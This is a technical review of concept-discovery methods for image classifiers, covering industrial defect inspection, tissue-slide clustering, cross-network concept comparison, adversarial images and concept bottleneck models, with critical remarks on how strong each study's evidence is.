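Researchers have also used concept discovery to study particular networks, for example to find out whether a model that inspects metal parts responds to the defects. In most published cases, the only check was that an expert looked at the concepts and agreed they made sense. In a few, researchers altered an image or the network's activations and measured the effect, which is stronger evidence.

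### Textiles, carbon fibre and solar panels

A network that classifies product photographs as sound or defective can reach perfect test accuracy by relying on lighting or a marker that happens to differ between the classes. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* looked for such shortcuts using ECLAD, which clusters image pixels by their activations in the network. It examined three DenseNet-121 convolutional classifiers, one for each of three inspection tasks.

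| | Glass-fibre textiles | Carbon-fibre reinforcement | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,800 in six classes | patches of 500 photographs, in three classes | 5,000 in four classes |
| Clusters | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Most important concepts | punctures, broken threads, missing bindings, bindings 11 mm apart, bindings 22 mm apart | folds in two directions, gaps | missing panels, broken panels, foreign objects |
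| Importance of the rest | below 0.01 | below 0.3 or 0.03 | below 0.04 |

The carbon-fibre column has two values because the paper's text and a caption give different numbers. The lower value is more plausible, since the gap concept, which ranked third, scored only 0.14.

The original ECLAD computes a gradient for every class. The industrial version first combines an image's class scores y into a single number,

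g(y) = √( Σₖ Σₘ (y(k) − y(m))² )

which is large when the scores lie far apart. For the scores 5, 2 and 1, the differences are 3, 4 and 1, each counted twice, so g is √52, or about 7.2. The method computes how g changes with each pixel of the image and adds up the absolute values inside a concept's mask. It then averages these sums over the images that contain the concept and divides by the largest average. This takes one evaluation per image. The researchers put the original cost at the number of concepts times the number of classes, or 120 evaluations per image for the textiles. The first ECLAD paper counted only one plus the number of classes, so the real saving may be closer to sevenfold.

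The faster score has no sign and isn't specific to a class, so it can't show which class a concept supports. It also sums over pixels, whereas the original score averaged over them. A concept that covers 1,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.01 therefore scores as high as one that covers 10 pixels with a gradient of 1. Small defects tend to score lower as a result, and the low score of the carbon-fibre gaps may partly reflect their size.

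Experts agreed that the top concepts matched the cues they would use, but nobody altered the images to test whether the network relies on those cues. For carbon fibre, the researchers conclude that the network relies on the centre of a fold rather than its brightness. A mask can't establish this, but brightening or darkening the folded patches could.

The concepts also helped check the data. The gap concept appeared in some images labelled "normal", and some of these did contain gaps. The puncture concept appeared at the start of broken threads, which fits the experts' knowledge that punctures can cause breakages. These findings don't depend on the importance scores, because an expert can confirm a gap by looking at the photograph.

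### SPACE: keeping defects at their original size

Inspection cameras usually photograph every part from the same distance, so the size of a hole can show whether it is a normal feature or a defect. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, which destroys this information about size. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* uses square patches instead of segments and tiles them instead of enlarging them.

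SPACE first cuts each image of a class into n × n squares. It then runs Grad-CAM, a saliency method, scores each square by the average of its nonzero saliency values, and keeps the top 10 per cent of squares in each image. A square with ten pixels at 0.9 and zeros elsewhere ranks above a square with 0.5 everywhere, so a small defect can be selected over a large, mildly relevant area. The researchers argue that this scoring makes the selection robust to noisy saliency maps. That seems doubtful, because one stray bright pixel among zeros would also give its square a high score.

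Next, SPACE repeats each square n times across and n times down to fill the input. With n = 6, a 210-pixel image gives squares 35 pixels wide, and the 36 copies stay at the original scale. Enlarging the square instead would stretch a five-pixel hole to 30 pixels. However, tiling adds seams and repeats the hole 36 times. The researchers advise against SPACE when the images already contain features that resemble the seams.

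The network then processes the tiled images. SPACE flattens each image's activation maps, reduces them to 30 numbers with PCA and clusters the results with OPTICS, a density-based algorithm like HDBSCAN. It then scores the clusters with TCAV, using random patches from the other classes for comparison. It tiles these patches too, so seams alone shouldn't make a concept look important. ACE lacks this safeguard because it compares its padded segments with whole photographs.

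The researchers compared SPACE with ACE on photographs of cracked concrete and metal nuts, using three network designs and ten random seeds for each. They judged by eye whether each concept showed the feature that defines its class. SPACE returned fewer concepts, but a larger share of them showed that feature. In two example runs on a VGG-16 trained on concrete, it found one concept, cracks, with a TCAV score of 1. About 80 per cent of ACE's concepts for the same network showed plain concrete, and most of those that showed cracks scored close to zero. SPACE's results still depend on n. For nuts with coloured marks, raising n from 7 to 14 increased the number of concepts from 3 to 18.

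The share of fitting concepts is a questionable measure, because a method can score well by returning one safe concept, and every shortcut it finds counts as a failure. Shortcuts were the important finding in the paper's most interesting case.

That case came from an industrial partner, which had 139 photographs of sound metal castings and 141 of defective ones, mostly with pinholes. The network classified the test images perfectly. SPACE found the pinholes, but also a yellow line along an edge and letters on the back of the part, with similarly high scores. A domain expert explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, which gave them a slightly different shape and different identifying letters. The network could therefore recognise the mould instead of the defect, and the test images couldn't reveal this because their defective parts also came from the other mould.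 ACE found the yellow lines in some large segments but no concept for pinholes.

The expert's explanation confirms that the data contained a leak, which is more than agreeing that a concept looks sensible. The TCAV scores are the evidence that the network used the leak. Painting over the letters and running the network again would have directly tested whether it did. The researchers say the discovery made it possible to mitigate the problem, but they give no results for a retrained network.

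### Clusters in tissue slides

Two medical studies from 2026 apply clustering to microscope scans of tissue, which are so large that networks process them in small tiles. *CLEAR-HPV* looks for tissue patterns associated with human papillomavirus. One version uses k-means to sort the network's tile vectors into a fixed number of clusters, without concept labels. A quick pass over small batches sets the starting centres, and ordinary k-means then runs on all the tiles.

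*Deep Learning-Based Diagnosis of Epithelial Ovarian Cancer from Whole-Slide Histopathology Images* clusters only the tiles with the highest attention, the weight that the diagnostic network gives each tile. It uses a Gaussian mixture model and chooses the number of clusters by the elbow method, which finds the point after which adding clusters only slightly reduces the distances within them. It uses PCA to plot the tiles in two dimensions.

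Selecting tiles by attention has a similar drawback to selecting patches by Grad-CAM. The clusters can show what the network weights heavily, but not signs of disease that it wrongly ignores. Tiles with high attention may also have little effect on the diagnosis, so it would be useful to check this by removing a cluster's tiles and repeating the diagnosis.

### Do different networks find the same concepts?

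Concept vectors from two networks can't be compared directly, because the networks have different channels. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) instead compared where the concepts appear. They studied three object detectors, YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, which were all trained on COCO's everyday scenes but used different convolutional networks.

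ICE, the NMF method, was run on several layers of each detector. A concept's mask is the region where its rescaled map exceeds 0.25. The similarity of two concepts is the intersection over union of their masks, averaged over 100 test images.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the researchers looked for five concepts per layer. In the best-matching layers, these were hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background, and each had a counterpart in the other two detectors. On photographs of people from COCO, with ten concepts per layer, they could match only some, such as legs, heads and background, and some of the others made no sense to people. They recommend using similar images for such comparisons.

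That recommendation makes matching easier but a match less informative. In portraits, the hair is nearly always at the top and the neck at the bottom, so two networks could produce overlapping masks without responding to the same thing. One might respond to mouths and the other to bare skin, and both would mark the lower face. The comparison also needs a baseline from untrained networks, because Boubekki and colleagues found that even random weights give segments that often fit objects. Mikriukov and colleagues inspected the matches by eye and didn't test whether removing matched concepts affected the detectors in the same way.

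In a second experiment, they trained concept vectors on example patches and measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activations of the test images. They then correlated the similarity scores from one layer with those from another. If three images score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in one layer and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in another, the correlation is perfect even though the values differ. Layers at the same relative depth tended to be most alike, except that MobileNetV3, the network inside Faster R-CNN, resembled the other two both near its beginning and around its middle. The example patches all came from concepts that ICE had found in YOLOv5, so the experiment tests how well the other detectors represent those concepts and could miss concepts that only the other detectors have.

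### What adversarial images change inside a network

An adversarial image is a photograph with small changes calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. People may not notice the changes. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, used PCA and NMF to study how such images affect concepts in five ImageNet classifiers. They took 50 photographs from each of eight classes and made 42,000 altered versions using three techniques, as well as 400 with a visible patch.

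The activations of the altered images differed more from those of the originals with each layer. For the two techniques that made the largest changes, the cosine similarity fell to nearly 0.2 in the last layers of two of the networks.

The researchers then ran NMF separately on the original and altered photographs and matched the concepts by the overlap of their masks. When ResNet-18 mistook altered fire trucks for taxis, a windscreen concept remained but covered different areas, and the concept for the bottom of the cabin fell from first to third in importance. With one technique, a new concept appeared that nobody could interpret. Some of these differences could come from NMF, which may return different concepts each time it runs. But the technique that altered the images least also changed the fewest concepts, which suggests that the alterations caused much of the difference.

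Mikriukov and colleagues then subtracted the original activations from the altered ones and applied PCA to the difference. Between 0.3 and 11.5 per cent of the PCA directions accounted for half of its variance, depending on the network and technique. They conclude that a few meaningful directions make up the change. This seems too strong for some networks, because explaining 90 per cent of the variance in ResNet-18 took up to 58 per cent of the directions, or about 300 of 512. PCA also concentrates the variance of ordinary activations, so a comparison with those would help.

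For their best evidence, they set the negative values of the change to zero, used NMF to find three components in the result, and then shifted the original activations along one component at a time. In each case they show, shifting along at least one component lowered the probability of the correct class and raised that of the wrong one, though more slowly than the full change did. PCA's directions had a weaker effect. Some of the NMF components therefore affect the output, although the shifted activations may not correspond to any possible photograph.

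The components also depended mainly on the wrong answer the alteration was meant to produce. For ResNet-50 and the answer "taxi", many components pointed in similar directions whether the original photograph showed a vehicle, an animal or a fruit. This similarity is partly expected, because the layer the researchers examined feeds almost directly into the class scores, and any change there that raises the taxi score has to align with the taxi weights. Comparing these components with NMF concepts from ordinary taxi photographs would show whether they occur only in adversarial images. The researchers suggest using such patterns to detect altered images but leave this to future work.

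### Classifiers built on discovered concepts

A concept bottleneck model calculates how strongly each concept is present in an image, then predicts the class from those values alone. Earlier versions needed a list of concepts in advance, with no guarantee that the network represented them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), Schrodi, Schur and colleagues used NMF to get the list from the network's activations.

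Their model takes a trained network without its final layer and computes the cosine similarity between its activations and each concept vector. After rescaling, each similarity s passes through a gate,

max(0, s − o)

where o is a threshold that the model learns for each concept. With a threshold of 1, similarities of 2.4, 1.3 and 0.6 become 1.4, 0.3 and 0. A linear layer turns the remaining values into class scores, and penalties during training keep both the number of active concepts and the number of large weights low.

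| Images | Network | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy from concepts (%) | Concepts available | Concepts used per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 79.0 | 3,000 | 21 |
| CUB birds | ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 200 | 81 |
| Places-365 scenes | ResNet-18 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 1,825 | 51 |

On ImageNet, an earlier model with a predefined list of concepts reached 78.1 per cent accuracy and used about 4,200 concepts per image. Without the gate and dropout, which randomly switches off concepts during training, the NMF model reached 79.6 per cent but used nearly all 3,000 of its concepts. Reducing that number to 21 lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points.

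The overall accuracy is weak evidence of NMF's contribution. The 3,000 concepts outnumber the channels in ResNet-50's last stage, so the similarities could preserve nearly all the information even if the concept vectors were random. The small number of active concepts is more impressive, and running the same gate on random vectors would show how much of this sparsity is due to NMF.

Schrodi and colleagues removed the blade from a photograph of a chain saw, and the similarity to the blade concept fell. When they removed an ostrich's head and neck from another photograph, the matching concepts dropped out of the top five. These edits cover only two photographs, and they test what the concepts respond to, not how much the class depends on them.

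The researchers also corrected mistakes by editing weights. In one example, the model mistook an electric ray for a stingray, scoring electric ray 1.65 and stingray 1.97. A concept labelled "blue dotted ray skin" had a similarity of 2.45 and a weight of 0.68 for stingray. Lowering this weight to 0.54 would reduce the stingray score to about 1.63 and correct the answer, but it would also affect every other image with that concept. The researchers asked a language model, GPT-4o, to propose such edits. The proposed changes were often too large, so the researchers used the test images to scale them down, which makes the results a best case. When they used training images instead, the edits still corrected the original mistake but sometimes caused others.

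In a bottleneck model, the concepts' contributions add up to the class score, but the explanation is clear only if the concepts have clear names. The researchers labelled the concepts by hand for ten ImageNet classes, which they name as the main limitation. Their labels for the ray included "green", "meadow" and a question mark. The explanation also describes the new model, which may reach the same answer as the original network for different reasons.

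Training a new linear layer can compensate for some of what NMF leaves out, but an unchanged network given the rebuilt activations can't adjust in this way. *FACE* (2025) found that such a network can misclassify many images from individual classes. With CRAFT's NMF concepts, a ResNet-34 classified only 40 per cent of "Train" images correctly. An average over many classes, such as the small loss of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured, can hide such failures. *FACE* adds a penalty to NMF for changing the network's class probabilities, and it preserved the predicted class in every case tested. Because the method optimises for preserving predictions, this result doesn't show that its concepts are easier to recognise.

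*Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) applies NMF to image patches and connects the resulting concepts in a graph, which a graph attention network then classifies. The graph could capture relations between concepts that a linear layer misses, but the class score is no longer a sum of the concepts' contributions. The method tries between 6 and 16 concepts and favors sets in which each concept's strongest patches come from a single class. A pattern that several classes share, such as a wheel, may therefore count against a set even if the network uses it.

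### What case reports leave open

Only two of the inspection studies compare discovery methods on the same task. One compares SPACE with ACE, the other compares *CLEAR-HPV* with several simpler baselines, and in both the researchers were testing their own method. NMF might have found the same concepts as ECLAD, or better ones, in the textiles and solar panels. An ordinary saliency map might have been enough to reveal the letters on the castings.

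Successes are also probably overrepresented in published cases, because a team whose clusters show no recognisable concept has little to write up. The number of failed attempts behind each discovery is therefore unknown. Even in a published case, experts who see the concepts they expected have little reason to keep looking for a shortcut the method missed.

Trials with planted shortcuts would give a better estimate. Inspectors could receive a set of trained networks without being told which of them had learned from data with a hidden leak, like the casting letters. The organisers could then count how many leaks the inspectors found with each method and how often they raised a false alarm.
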